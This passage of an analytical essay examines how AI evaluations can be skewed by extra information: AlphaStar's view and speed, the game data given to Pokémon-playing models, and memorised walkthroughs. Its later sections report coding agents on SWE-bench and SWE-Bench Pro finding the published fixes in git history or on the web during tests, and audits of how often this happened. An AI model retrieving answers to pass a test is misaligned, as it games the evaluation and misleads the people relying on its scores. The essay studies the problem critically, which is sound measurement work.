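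The anonymous games also gave people little chance to study the agent over several games and find a weakness, as MaNa had done in January. Vinyals and colleagues say they did not directly measure how well it would hold up against repeated attempts to exploit it. Anonymity was hard to keep, and they stopped an earlier round of testing after players identified the agent. According to Korzekwa, one way to recognise it was that it never used control groups, which skilled players use to select their units quickly.

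The agent did not need control groups because it could select any set of its units directly. Its information still differed from a person's. It received numbers instead of an image, including facts that people have to infer or remember, such as an enemy's armour upgrades and the time until a unit can attack again. It also received data on units hidden behind others on the screen. It could target off-screen locations more accurately than a person can, but it was less accurate on-screen because its clicks fell on a fixed grid. Vinyals and colleagues saw little sign that it exploited these extra abilities, and suggested this was because it had learned from human games.

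Descriptions for the general public were less exact. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals says AlphaStar cannot act outside its camera view. The paper says this limit applied only to certain actions, such as placing a building.

The paper also contains the best direct measurement of the wide view's effect. Agents trained only to imitate human games beat the game's strongest standard bot 96% of the time when they could see the whole map and 87% when they had to use a camera. The wide view therefore inflated the win rate by 9 points, and the share of games the agent did not win more than tripled with the camera. This result supports the critics more than DeepMind's January statement did, but a bot is a much weaker opponent than MaNa, and these agents had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

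Vinyals and colleagues ran a similar test of speed limits on agents trained by reinforcement learning. On an internal scale, an agent with the normal limit was rated 1,540, one with half the limit 1,536 and one with no limit 1,392. The researchers suggest that an agent with unlimited speed may spend its training on perfecting small fights instead of learning varied strategies. TLO similarly told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the limits, AlphaStar often relied on one kind of unit and one perfectly executed attack, and that its play became more varied soon afterwards. But the rating tests used short training runs and other agents as opponents, so they do not show that speed was useless against people.

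### The opponent's information in training

AlphaStar also had a form of privileged information that caused little public argument. During reinforcement learning, its asymmetric critic received the opponent's observations as well as AlphaStar's own, so it could account for an army that AlphaStar had not yet found.

In a test against a fixed set of opponents, AlphaStar agents won 82% of their games when the critic used in training also saw the opponent's observations, and 22% when it saw only the agent's own side. The policy itself never received the opponent's observations, so AlphaStar kept the benefit in its online games, and the critic's extra information did not distort its measured skill.

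AlphaStar's wide camera view had a much smaller measured effect than the critic, but it gave the agent extra information during the match itself. Someone who objects to the view on those grounds has no similar reason to object to the critic, which had access to what the fog hid but was used only in training.

### Whether the match had to be equal

People who want equal conditions usually want to know whether the agent makes better decisions. Korzekwa says we already know that computers can do many things faster than people and keep track of more at once, so a win that relies on these advantages teaches us less. Blizzard also designed the game for players with human limits. A Stalker army that loses to Immortals when a person controls it may win when software controls each unit separately, so the players no longer face the same strategic problem. Someone replying to Korzekwa argued that the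 purpose of a speed limit is to rule out other explanations for a win, whether or not anyone thinks the match was unfair.

The opposing view is that seeing more and acting faster are part of being good at StarCraft. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, observe that people praise a human player for calculating further ahead or handling stress better, but may consider the same advantage unfair in a machine. They also cite Haomiao Huang's argument that AlphaStar was right to make the most of its strengths, because DeepMind wanted methods for solving real problems. An agent that manages a power grid, for example, should use every reading it can get, even if a person would need many screens to see them all.

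Canaan and colleagues go further and argue that complete fairness is impossible. They list seven respects in which the sides can differ: input, output, experience, knowledge of the game, computing power, emotions and common sense. An opponent equal in all seven would have to be more or less human. A camera only partly addresses one of them. Some AlphaStar agents had practised for the equivalent of 200 years, while a person knows what a wall is before ever seeing the game.

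The same argument arose over OpenAI Five, an agent for the team game Dota 2 that beat the world champions in April 2019. It received the health and attack strength of every unit in sight at once, whereas a person has to click on each unit to see them. Its reaction time of 200 milliseconds was within human range in theory, but one researcher noted that it interrupted spells in ways that looked impossible for people. More recently, Elon Musk proposed a match between xAI's Grok 5 and the best League of Legends team. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), his conditions were that the AI would watch the game through a camera and would react and click no faster than an average person.

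Partial limits on a program are still useful when complete fairness is impossible, because a claim usually depends on only some of the differences between the program and human players. DeepMind said in January 2019 that better decisions had won the matches. To support that claim, the program and the professionals needed similar views of the game and similar speeds, which they did not have in the December games. The ten wins would have supported the narrower claim that a program connected directly to the game could beat professionals, whatever the reason for the wins.

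Testers can't match an agent's speed and precision exactly to a human's, but they could follow another suggestion from the replies to Korzekwa and limit both to slightly below human level. It would then be hard to attribute a win to speed or precision, but a loss would be ambiguous, because the agent might have made better decisions and been too slow to carry them out.

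## Pokémon: language models given game data that human players do not see

Speed complicated the arguments about AlphaStar, but it hardly matters in the early Pokémon games, which wait for the player to press a button. A language model can take a minute to choose each step without a disadvantage. Arguments about its results are therefore mostly about what information it had access to during play and what it had already learned about the game.

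*Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue* are nearly identical games for the Game Boy, a handheld console. The player explores a region called Kanto, catches and trains creatures, wins eight gym badges and then has to beat four elite trainers and a champion. A person plays by looking at a screen of 160 by 144 pixels and pressing eight buttons.

In early 2025, Anthropic began streaming its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet as it played *Pokémon Red*, which it never finished. On 28 March, Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, started a similar stream of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), records that Gemini finished the game on 2 May after 813 hours.

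### What the 2025 harnesses supplied

Both harnesses read the console's working memory, where the game stores exact values such as the player's coordinates. Zhang describes Gemini's inputs on the project's own page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). Anthropic did not publish Claude's full harness, but its developer released a simplified version. The blogger Qingze Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, describes that version and what the streamed one added. The two set-ups compare as follows:

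| Information or tool | Claude playing Red | Gemini playing Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Yes, with a coordinate grid | Yes, with a grid |
| Values from the game's memory | Text on the state of the game, such as position and party | Position, party and map details |
| Labelled tiles | Walkable tiles marked | Type of each tile (water, grass, cuttable tree and so on) and exits to other maps |
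| Text map | None | Every tile explored so far, with a count of visits |
| Route-finding | A tool that walks to a chosen point on the screen | A second copy of Gemini that plans routes across the explored map |
| Notes | A collection of notes that Claude wrote itself | Summaries about every 100 turns, and lists of goals |
| Critic | A second copy of Claude | Another copy of Gemini, every 25 turns |

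Gemini also had a helper for boulder-pushing puzzles. Like the route-finder and the critic, this was Gemini itself with special instructions. Such helpers give the model more time to think but no new facts about the game. The tile labels and the text map do supply facts about the game, and Gemini received more of these facts than Claude did.

The labels mattered because neither model could read the screen well. To take one of the exits from Cerulean City, the player has to cut down a small tree. Claude could not tell this tree from other scenery, while Gemini's harness identified it from the game's memory and labelled it. According to Google's report, Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to use the raw pixels, so the harness had to translate the screen into text. During one part of the game, Zhang removed the screenshots, and Gemini played about as well without them. This informal ablation suggests that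 the screenshots contributed little and that Gemini got most of its information about the screen from the game data.

### Why Gemini's finish did not make it the better model

At one point while both streams were running, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude in about a third as many actions, roughly 68,000 against 215,000. This gap is not a reliable measure of the models' relative skill, because their harnesses gave them different information and tools, and an "action" in one harness could contain more button presses than in the other.

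Zhang also kept changing Gemini's harness during the first run. Zhang added the route-finder while Gemini was stuck in a maze, and the boulder helper after Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles in the last cave. Zhang says these changes were meant to improve the model's general reasoning and were not hints about particular places. The one exception, according to Zhang, was an instruction to talk to a certain character twice to get a key, because of a bug in the game.

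A second run, with a fixed harness, took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first, and showed that Gemini could finish without changes to the harness along the way. Zhang also used a newer version of Gemini, so the shorter time does not show how much the improved harness helped. The comparison with Claude was no fairer than before, because Gemini still had the map and the detailed labels.

Zhang asked viewers not to treat the streams as a benchmark and wrote, "You can't really make direct comparisons." A fair test would run both models several times in the same harness, which is expensive when one game takes weeks. When Zhang did compare two Gemini models in the same harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro progressed much faster than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often failed to find even fairly simple routes. The harness was not enough for just any model to finish the game, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's own ability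 clearly mattered too.

### Whether a map makes up for a memory that people have

Some viewers thought the text map was cheating. According to Zhang's page, the map compensates for the fact that language models could not yet build mental maps on their own, as people naturally do while playing.

The argument has some force. The map contained only tiles that Gemini had already explored, so it did not reveal hidden areas. The models also had real trouble building maps themselves. *Research Notes*, a developer's account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Red, reports that almost no model could turn screenshots and text maps into a usable map of an area. Replacing the screenshot with exact data on which tiles were blocked did not help.

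Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend a smaller text map on similar grounds in *Continual Harness*. The map covers the visible screen plus a narrow margin, and they argue that it contains what a person could read off the screen. The margin is a minor exception, because a person cannot see past the screen's edge.

However, Gemini's map took each tile's type from the game's memory, so every type was correct and Gemini could not forget a tile. A person's mental map has gaps and mistakes because it comes from looking at the screen. Gemini's map therefore hid a weakness of the model, as the position sensor did in indoor navigation.

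The defence therefore holds for the claim that Gemini can plan a long game once it knows where things are, but not for the claim that it can play from what a person sees, because remembering places is a large part of playing Pokémon.

Notes are also a memory aid, but they rely more on the model, which has to decide what to write and can write something false. Hu reports Anthropic's comparison of two Claude models after 14,000 steps. The older model, Sonnet 3.5, had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had 10 well-organised files and three badges. Both models could keep notes, so access to notes cannot explain the difference.

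### Removing the aids

Zhang later removed the hand-written helpers. Starting with *Yellow Legacy*, a modified version of *Pokémon Yellow*, Gemini received general tools for writing programs and defining its own helpers. It finished *Yellow Legacy* in August 2025 and *Pokémon Crystal* that November. The tools it made did not always work. Karten and colleagues describe a loop of 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours, in which Gemini repeatedly called its own menu tool in the wrong format. By spring 2026, Gemini had also finished *Blue* without the text map or ready-made data about walkable tiles, although it could still write programs to plan routes.

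Claude Opus 4.7 reached the end of Pokémon Red in May 2026. Its predecessors had failed in large part because of poor vision. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building because it ignored a key card on the floor. Opus 4.6 reached the last cave after about 30,000 steps but then got stuck for months because, unlike Opus 4.7, it could not recognise the switches it had to push boulders onto.

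The harness had also changed. Hu notes that Opus 4.7 could zoom in on parts of the screen and save screenshots for later reference, while the critic and some of the visual hints were gone. The developer also let it enter longer sequences of buttons in one step, so its step count is not comparable with those of earlier models. Better vision is the most likely reason for its success, since it could see the switches without zooming, but separating the effect of vision from that of the harness would require running the older models in the new harness. Luck may have helped too. Earlier models used an item to leave the cave, which reset the puzzles they had solved, but Opus 4.7 had thrown that item away.

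Other developers still give their agents a lot of help. In September 2026, Jev, a decision model rather than a language model, beat Red in under a week. According to *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026), it chose from a list of options, and Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck. In October, GPT-6 Astra played *World of Warcraft* from network data and game files instead of the picture on the screen (Downing, 2026, *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*).

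### Claude Fable 5 and the screenshot-only run

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and announced that it had beaten *FireRed*, a 2004 remake of Red, with "a minimal, vision-only harness". According to the caption of a time-lapse video, the model used only raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra game-state information. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* (2026) contrasted this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had needed an overlay to interpret the game's graphics.

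If Anthropic's description is complete, Fable 5 played without the game data that earlier models received and human players do not see. This would be a very large improvement. Hu compares this result with VideoGameBench, where models play from screenshots in real time and the best had completed at most 0.9% of Crystal.

The announcement leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge the run. Anthropic did not publish the harness, define "minimal", or give the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts. The definition matters because Karten and colleagues also call their simplest harness minimalist, and it includes a text map read from the game's memory. Anthropic's page also does not explain how the model kept track of its progress, although a whole playthrough is far too long to fit into a model's input at once. The number of attempts matters because finishing on the first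 try would be much better evidence of a reliable ability than finishing once after twenty failures.

Hu independently examined nine public harnesses for playing Pokémon and found that only one gave the model screenshots alone. Some harnesses described as providing only the screen also supplied coordinates from the game's memory. The label "vision-only" is therefore weak evidence of what the model receives unless the harness's developer publishes the code.

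### An independent run of FireRed

In July 2026, Hu tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with a harness of about 800 lines of code. At each turn, Fable 5 received one enlarged screenshot and its own notes. It could press buttons and rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, a summary written by the model replaced the recent history. Hu's copy of FireRed was a Chinese fan translation, so the model also had to read small Chinese characters.

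Fable 5 won the first gym badge at turn 1,785, when the run had cost $65.40. By turn 2,000, when Hu stopped the run, the model had reached the next route and beaten four more trainers. This is a single run by one blogger, but Hu published the code, the logs and every frame, so other people can check it. The run is good evidence that Fable 5 can make steady progress from screenshots and notes.

It is much weaker evidence that the model can finish the game. Hu concludes that finishing is only a question of budget, but Opus 4.6 also made good progress in Red before it got stuck near the end. Hu's figures give very different estimates of how many turns a full game would take. By one figure, the 2,000 turns covered 2.5 to 3 hours of a game that takes a person about 25 hours, which implies a total of 17,000 to 20,000 turns. By the game's own clock, the same turns covered only 19 minutes, which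 implies a total of about 158,000.

Hu describes the game as running in real time while the model thought, but the game's clock showed only 19 minutes for a session of nearly seven hours, which suggests that the game was paused most of the time. This probably made little difference, because the game waits for the player anyway.

### What the model remembered

In the logs Hu read, Fable 5 seemed to know about parts of the game before reaching them. At turn 78, just after picking its first creature, it wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle, and that it should then go north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The rival picked Charmander on the next turn. The parcel first appeared in the game at turn 219.

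Later, the model identified a minor opponent from his opening line and tried to recall which creatures he used. Hu acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may not describe what happens inside it. But the name of the parcel cannot have come from the screen, and it almost certainly came from training data, since people have been writing guides to Kanto for decades.

The model has such a remembered walkthrough whenever it plays FireRed, rather than receiving it as an observation during the test, so the memory does not weaken the claim that Fable 5 can play FireRed from screenshots. But it does weaken the broader claim that the model can find its way through an unfamiliar game from screenshots, because there it would have no walkthrough to remember. Hu summarises the problem as "a clean input channel is not a clean knowledge state". The memory inflates the result for the broader claim much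 as an extra input would.

The same facts would count as extra information if a developer put them in the prompt. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a testbed built from Game Boy games, compiles a document of tips from earlier play, such as how to open the menu that lists the player's creatures. Zhang considered giving Gemini an external walkthrough but decided against it to keep things fair. Gemini could still get some of that information from its training, and its critic regularly drew on what it remembered to write a "Walkthrough" of what to do next.

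Developers cannot remove a model's memory of a game as easily as they can remove a map from the harness. Hu's instructions told Fable 5, in capitals, not to rely on what it remembered of Pokémon games, but the model still planned ahead from memory. In the second Gemini run, Zhang told the model to act like a player completely new to the game. Google's report says this seemed to work in part. The model made fewer mistakes from confusing Blue with other Pokémon games, though the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge in a few important places.

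Those confusions show that memory can lower a score too. In Blue, a thirsty guard blocks a road until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, the guard wants tea, which does not exist in Blue. Gemini spent many hours looking for the tea in Blue.

Google's report also describes a problem that Gemini probably could not have solved by recalling a guide, since Zhang's harness created it. On a sloping road, the game pushed the player's character into a spot, and moving out of it required pressing buttons faster than the harness allowed. After four hours, Gemini thought of using Fly, a move that carries the player to a town already visited. Gemini needed to know what Fly does, but it had to work out for itself that the move would help.

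How much a model's memory of the game counts against it also depends on which people it is compared with. People who played Red as children also know about the parcel, and nobody would call that cheating, but first-time players have to learn about it from the shopkeeper. All the results described here for Red, Blue and FireRed come from the same region, Kanto, as does GPT's completion of Red, which Hu mentions. Models may remember the region in different detail, so even two models in the same harness may not start with the same information.

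### A game the model probably did not know

Hu first tried the same harness and model on a Chinese version of Crystal. Fable 5 never got past the first long route in 763 turns, during which restarts sent it back to the beginning three times. It did correctly infer that it could jump down ledges but not climb them, and it recorded its failed attempts. Hu noticed that the model had known FireRed's sequence of events in detail but remembered only the general aims of Crystal. One interrupted run on a difficult route is only weak evidence that this difference in memory mattered.

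A longer comparison followed about a month after the FireRed run. In *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), Hu reports giving Fable 5 a Chinese translation of *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a Spanish fan-made game released in January 2026. The model is unlikely to have seen a guide to it in training. The harness and the limit of 2,000 turns stayed the same. These are again single runs:

| After 2,000 turns | FireRed | Fan-made game |
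|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge, then part of the next route | Middle of the first mission |
| Time a person would need to get there | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Text produced (tokens) | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |
| Updates to notes | 68 | 66 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

Fable 5 got through about a third as much of the fan-made game, measured by the time a person would need. Hu also counted 3.4 times as many uses of the word "blocked" in the model's writing, but did not record actual collisions. Because the model wrote 80% more in the second run, its rate of using the word only roughly doubled, from about 0.5 to 1.0 per thousand tokens.

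The model still learned the menus, won a rematch against a trainer who had beaten it, and worked out which kinds of water it could cross. Its main difficulty was remembering where things were. At turn 456, it stood in front of a building that looked like a Pokémon Center, where players heal their creatures, and walked on. At turn 1,570, a character sent it to the Pokémon Center on that island. It went back to its starting base instead, and at turn 1,968 it was still guessing where the building was. Gemini's 2025 harness would have recorded the entrance on the text map as soon as Gemini explored it, so Gemini would not have had to remember the location.

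### Why the two games do not isolate memory

Hu changed both the game and what the model knew about it, so the slower progress may not be due only to Fable 5 having no walkthrough to remember. The fan-made game begins in a warehouse maze, which Hu considers much nastier than the first town in FireRed. A model with no memory of either game might also have moved more slowly through the warehouse.

Measuring progress in human playing time corrects for some of this, because a maze slows people down too. But the correction is complete only if the maze slows a model and a person by the same proportion, and language models are unusually bad at navigating. The playing times are also estimates, and with one run of each game, chance could explain part of the difference.

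The model still had some relevant knowledge in the second run. The fan-made game reuses places and rules from FireRed, including the warehouse, and Fable 5 recalled that the original warehouse had doors with passwords. The test therefore compares detailed knowledge of a game with general knowledge of the series, although Hu calls it a test with "zero knowledge". The results make it likely that remembered guides helped in FireRed, but they do not show how much.

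Hu proposes running FireRed with a rearranged map as a next step. The graphics, rules and characters would stay familiar, so a change in performance would be easier to attribute to the model's memory of the map. The change would still not equal the value of that memory, because the memory would now mislead the model. For example, a model that walked north to find Viridian City would lose time that it would not have lost without any memory of the map. Adding a version that also has new place names would help separate the effect of losing correct directions from the effect of following wrong ones.

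Hu also suggests testing whether Fable 5 knows FireRed unusually well by asking several models obscure questions about the game, such as which creature a particular trainer uses first. Hu suspects that Anthropic may have trained Fable 5 on Pokémon specifically, because the company had used the game as a public showcase, but has no evidence for this. If other large models did equally well on the questions, ordinary internet text would be enough to explain Fable 5's knowledge.

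Another option is a game without a fixed route. *Slay the Spire*, in which players build a deck of cards and fight their way up a tower, generates a new path and new rewards each time. A model can remember good strategies but not the solution to a particular run. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Simon Chen, 2026) reports results from the research group Epoch AI on this game and its sequel. Frontier models could barely win a few months earlier, but they now win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. A memorised route cannot explain these wins, so they are better evidence of general game-playing skill than a finished run through Kanto. However, they do not show whether a model can find its way around a world it sees only in pictures.

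## Coding benchmarks: agents that could find the published fix

Many coding benchmarks consist of real bugs that programmers have since fixed. Because the fixes are public, coding agents have been able to look up the answers during the test, whereas Fable 5 knew about Oak's Parcel before its Pokémon run began.

### How a fixed bug becomes a test

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the best-known benchmark of this kind, from 12 popular Python projects. The projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users report problems ("issues") and programmers propose changes ("pull requests"). The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test failed before the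 fix and passed after it.

The agent receives the issue text and the code as it was before the fix. It edits the code, and a grader runs tests the agent has not seen. To succeed, the agent has to make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. An average project has 438,000 lines of code and the average fix changes about 33, so much of the work is finding the code to change.

Jimenez and colleagues measured how much a model's score improves when it is told where the fix belongs but not shown the fix itself. Claude 2, a model from 2023, solved 1.96% of tasks when a search program chose which files to show it. It solved 4.8% when it received the files that the published fix had changed, which an engineer would not know in advance. When those files showed only the code around the changed lines, it solved 5.9%, about three times the first score.

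Claude 2 could read only what the researchers put in its prompt. Later agents can run programs in a container, an isolated computer environment that holds the project's files. Git, the software that records a project's history, stores each change as a "commit". Resetting the project to an earlier date does not delete the later commits, so the fix may still be in the container. An agent with internet access can also find the corrected code on GitHub.

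Most readers take a SWE-bench score to mean that an agent could fix a bug nobody has fixed yet. Success by copying a published fix is no evidence of that. Copying is still useful when maintaining an old version of a program, where a programmer may properly take a fix from a newer version.

### The report of September 2025

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that people had checked, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. In September 2025, Jacob Kahn reported on the benchmark's GitHub page that its containers still held later commits. Gui (2026) recounts in *Coding or Cheating?* that agents had read commits containing the published fix.

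The maintainers replied that they had tried to remove the later history but that a bug had left some of it in place. They corrected the containers and said, based on a quick preliminary search, that the problem had affected a tiny fraction of runs, mostly by recent models.

Other evidence from that year suggests that the effect was small. CAISI, a US government centre, searched its logs of five models attempting 498 of the tasks. OpenAI's o3 had solved two tasks after reading newer versions of the code. Anthropic's Opus 4 had looked at some later commits, but never at the fix it needed.

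In November, the SWE-bench team (2025) compared submitted solutions with the published fixes. On average, 6.7% of a submission's solutions on SWE-bench Verified contained the published fix exactly, apart from comments. This is only a rough measure of copying, because two programmers can independently write the same one-line fix, a model can reproduce a fix it remembers from training, and an agent can look up a fix and rewrite it so that it no longer matches. One submission had a match rate of 3.2% on the 500 tasks that counted, but the rate appeared to be 78.7% because its developers had mistakenly uploaded over 1,700 extra answers. The team said it would ask for an explanation whenever a future submission matched more than 20% of the fixes.

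### Cursor's audit

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. Scale AI reported that the best models, which scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, scored about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro.

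SWE-Bench Pro had the same leak as its predecessor. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, describes how agents could find fixes in the project's history and on the web. It blocked both sources in its own tests, but warned that stronger models might find other ways around the test.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) measured how often this happened. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding agent and has its own model, Composer 2.5, that competes with Anthropic's models. Cursor also has its own benchmark, built from private code, so it gains if customers lose trust in the public ones.

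Jain had a language model audit the records of 731 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor was not told which runs had passed. It judged that the agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of runs and in the project's history in 9%. It classed 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, and the distinction between retrieving a fix and working it out is not always clear, since an agent may look up a fix after locating the bug.

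Jain then reran the benchmark with both sources closed. Agents received a copy of the project without its history and could access only listed sites for installing software. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. This widened Opus 4.8's lead from 12.4 points to 19.0. The result is more credible because it was worse for Cursor's own model, Composer, than for its competitor's.

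The same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages, gave these scores:

| Model and effort setting | Sources open | Sources closed | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8, high | 83.1% | 79.3% | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
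| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

The leak distorted comparisons between models more than most single scores. Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 with the sources open, but only 6.0 points higher with them closed. The leak also exaggerated the benefit of extra effort. Raising Opus 4.8 from high to maximum effort added 8.1 points with the sources open and 2.8 with them closed.

These drops depend partly on the test setup. Jain notes that agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when the instructions told them to keep working without stopping, and that Cursor's containers predated the SWE-bench maintainers' repair. Closing the web may also have prevented some successes by cutting off documentation that a programmer would normally consult. Readers also can't correct a published score by subtracting the drop Cursor measured. According to LLM Stats, Anthropic reported 69.2%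 for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, lower than either of Cursor's results.

### Using the fix and depending on it

It would be easy to conclude from the 63% that Opus 4.8 could really solve only the other 37% of its successes, or about 32% of the benchmark. But it solved 73.0% with the sources closed. If the audited runs are the ones behind the score, the numbers of tasks are roughly these:

- Solved with the sources open: 87.1% of 731 = 637
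- Solved by retrieving the fix: 63% of 637 = 401, worth 54.9 points
- Solved with the sources closed: 73.0% of 731 = 534
- Net loss: 637 − 534 = 103, or 14.1 points

If all 103 lost tasks were among the 401 on which Opus 4.8 had used the published fix, it solved the other 298 (74%) without retrieving anything.

The true share could be lower, because a second run also turns some failures into successes, but it can't be much below half. In the first run, Opus 4.8 solved 236 tasks without retrieval and failed 94. Even if it solved all 330 in the second run, it would have needed another 204 to reach 534, and those could only have come from the 401.

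The distortion, as defined at the start, depends on two separate quantities:

distortion = s × u × d

Here s is the score with the source open, u is the share of successes in which the agent used the source, and d is the share of those successes that the agent would lose without the source. The formula assumes that closing the source does not affect the other tasks. For Opus 4.8, s is 87.1, u is 0.63 and d is about 0.26, which gives a drop of 14.1 points. An audit of the agent's runs can estimate u, but estimating d requires a second run with the source closed. Jain gives no retrieval rate for Composer 2.5, so its larger drop could mean that it retrieved more fixes or that it was less able to solve the tasks without them.

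*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct count by tracking individual tasks across runs. A frontier model solved 351 tasks by copying the published fix from GitHub word for word. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it still solved 237 of them. The model therefore depended on the fix for 114 tasks, or 32% of those it had copied, which is close to the estimate for Opus 4.8. Those 114 tasks account for 15.6 points on the full benchmark, compared with 48 for all the copied solutions.

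Some of the 114 may have failed by chance. In a separate experiment with three open models, Dan and colleagues found that 65% of the variation in success came from differences between runs, after accounting for the task, the model and the harness. An agent that solves a task half the time has a 50% chance of failing it on a second attempt under the same conditions. Repeating the runs with GitHub accessible would show how many of the losses were due to chance.

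The older Opus 4.6 often used the published fix but depended on it little. Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, reviewed runs on SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026. According to VentureBeat, it judged that both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had passed by reading the answer in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. A summary of a conference talk by AI Engineer gives Datacurve's figures for attempts to recover a fix from the project's history: 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Google's Gemini models and none for OpenAI's GPT models. The summary does not include how many attempts succeeded. Yet Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point when the sources were closed in Jain's test. In the Center for AI Safety's closed test, it scored 56.7%, slightly more than the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. The harnesses differed, so this comparison is loose, but it gives no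 sign that Opus 4.6 needed the leak.

The amount that retrieval raises a score does not settle whether it counts as misconduct. An agent that copies a fix it could have written has still ignored the purpose of the test, if it understood that purpose, and a developer may care about that even when the score barely changes. A large gain from retrieval does not prove bad intent either, because some instructions do not say that the web is off limits, and searching for a known solution is normal practice at work.

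### Repairing the benchmark

SWE-Bench Pro had problems besides leaks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. An automated review, supervised by researchers, flagged 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and experienced engineers flagged 249. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made five months earlier.

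These defects probably made the leak more useful to agents. The published fix passes the tests by construction, even those that check for unstated details. An agent that writes its own correct solution may fail such a test because it chose a different name for something. Some of the 14 points that Opus 4.8 lost may therefore reflect requirements that no programmer could have guessed. If so, the drop overstates how much coding skill it lacked.

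Two groups have since repaired the benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, from September 2026, blocks code-hosting websites, hides leftover test files and revises 102 tasks. Dan and colleagues report that closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while 15 failures became passes, for a net loss of 171 passes.

Dan and colleagues released their own version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, in October 2026. They checked all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, which left 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the problems that automated audits had flagged. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the published fix had to solve it from the new text. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

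During a test, the agent's container can connect only to the language model, and the project's history no longer includes the fix. A grader then applies the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project, so nothing else the agent altered can affect the result.

Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, failing four. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 87.2%. On a set of 51 harder tasks, Opus 5 solved 98.0% and Haiku 5.5 solved 52.9%. The strongest agents can therefore fix nearly all of these bugs without looking up the answer.

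The newer model's 99.4% cannot be compared directly with Opus 4.8's 73.0%, because the tests were too different. Only 251 of the original 731 tasks had no repair of their own, and even those got an improved grader. In one repaired task, the hidden test had required a program to report an app's name as "Sample", while the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No model had solved it before the repair, but all five of the systems that Dan and colleagues cite solved it afterwards. The old grader had also failed 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, because it could not install the hidden tests over files that the agents had edited.

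Discarding tasks also affects the score. If the 89 discarded tasks still counted and Opus 5 had failed them all, its 638 successes would amount to 87.3%. Opus 4.8 scored almost exactly the same with the leaks open, but that is a coincidence. Measuring the progress between the two models would require running both on V2 under the same conditions.

Dan and colleagues also found that Opus 5, with the network open, contacted code-hosting websites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. Opus 4.8 had found the fix on the web in 57% of the runs that Jain audited. Opus 5 may have a weaker tendency to look for the fix, but the instructions, harness and tasks had also changed. The leak can no longer inflate a top score by much, because an agent that solves 99.4% of tasks without it can gain at most 0.6 percentage points.

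The repairs do not stop a model from recalling a fix from memory. The fixes are older than the models, so a model may have learned them in training, as Fable 5 had learned the route through Kanto. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that closing the network does not prevent such recall.

### What agents learn from leaky training

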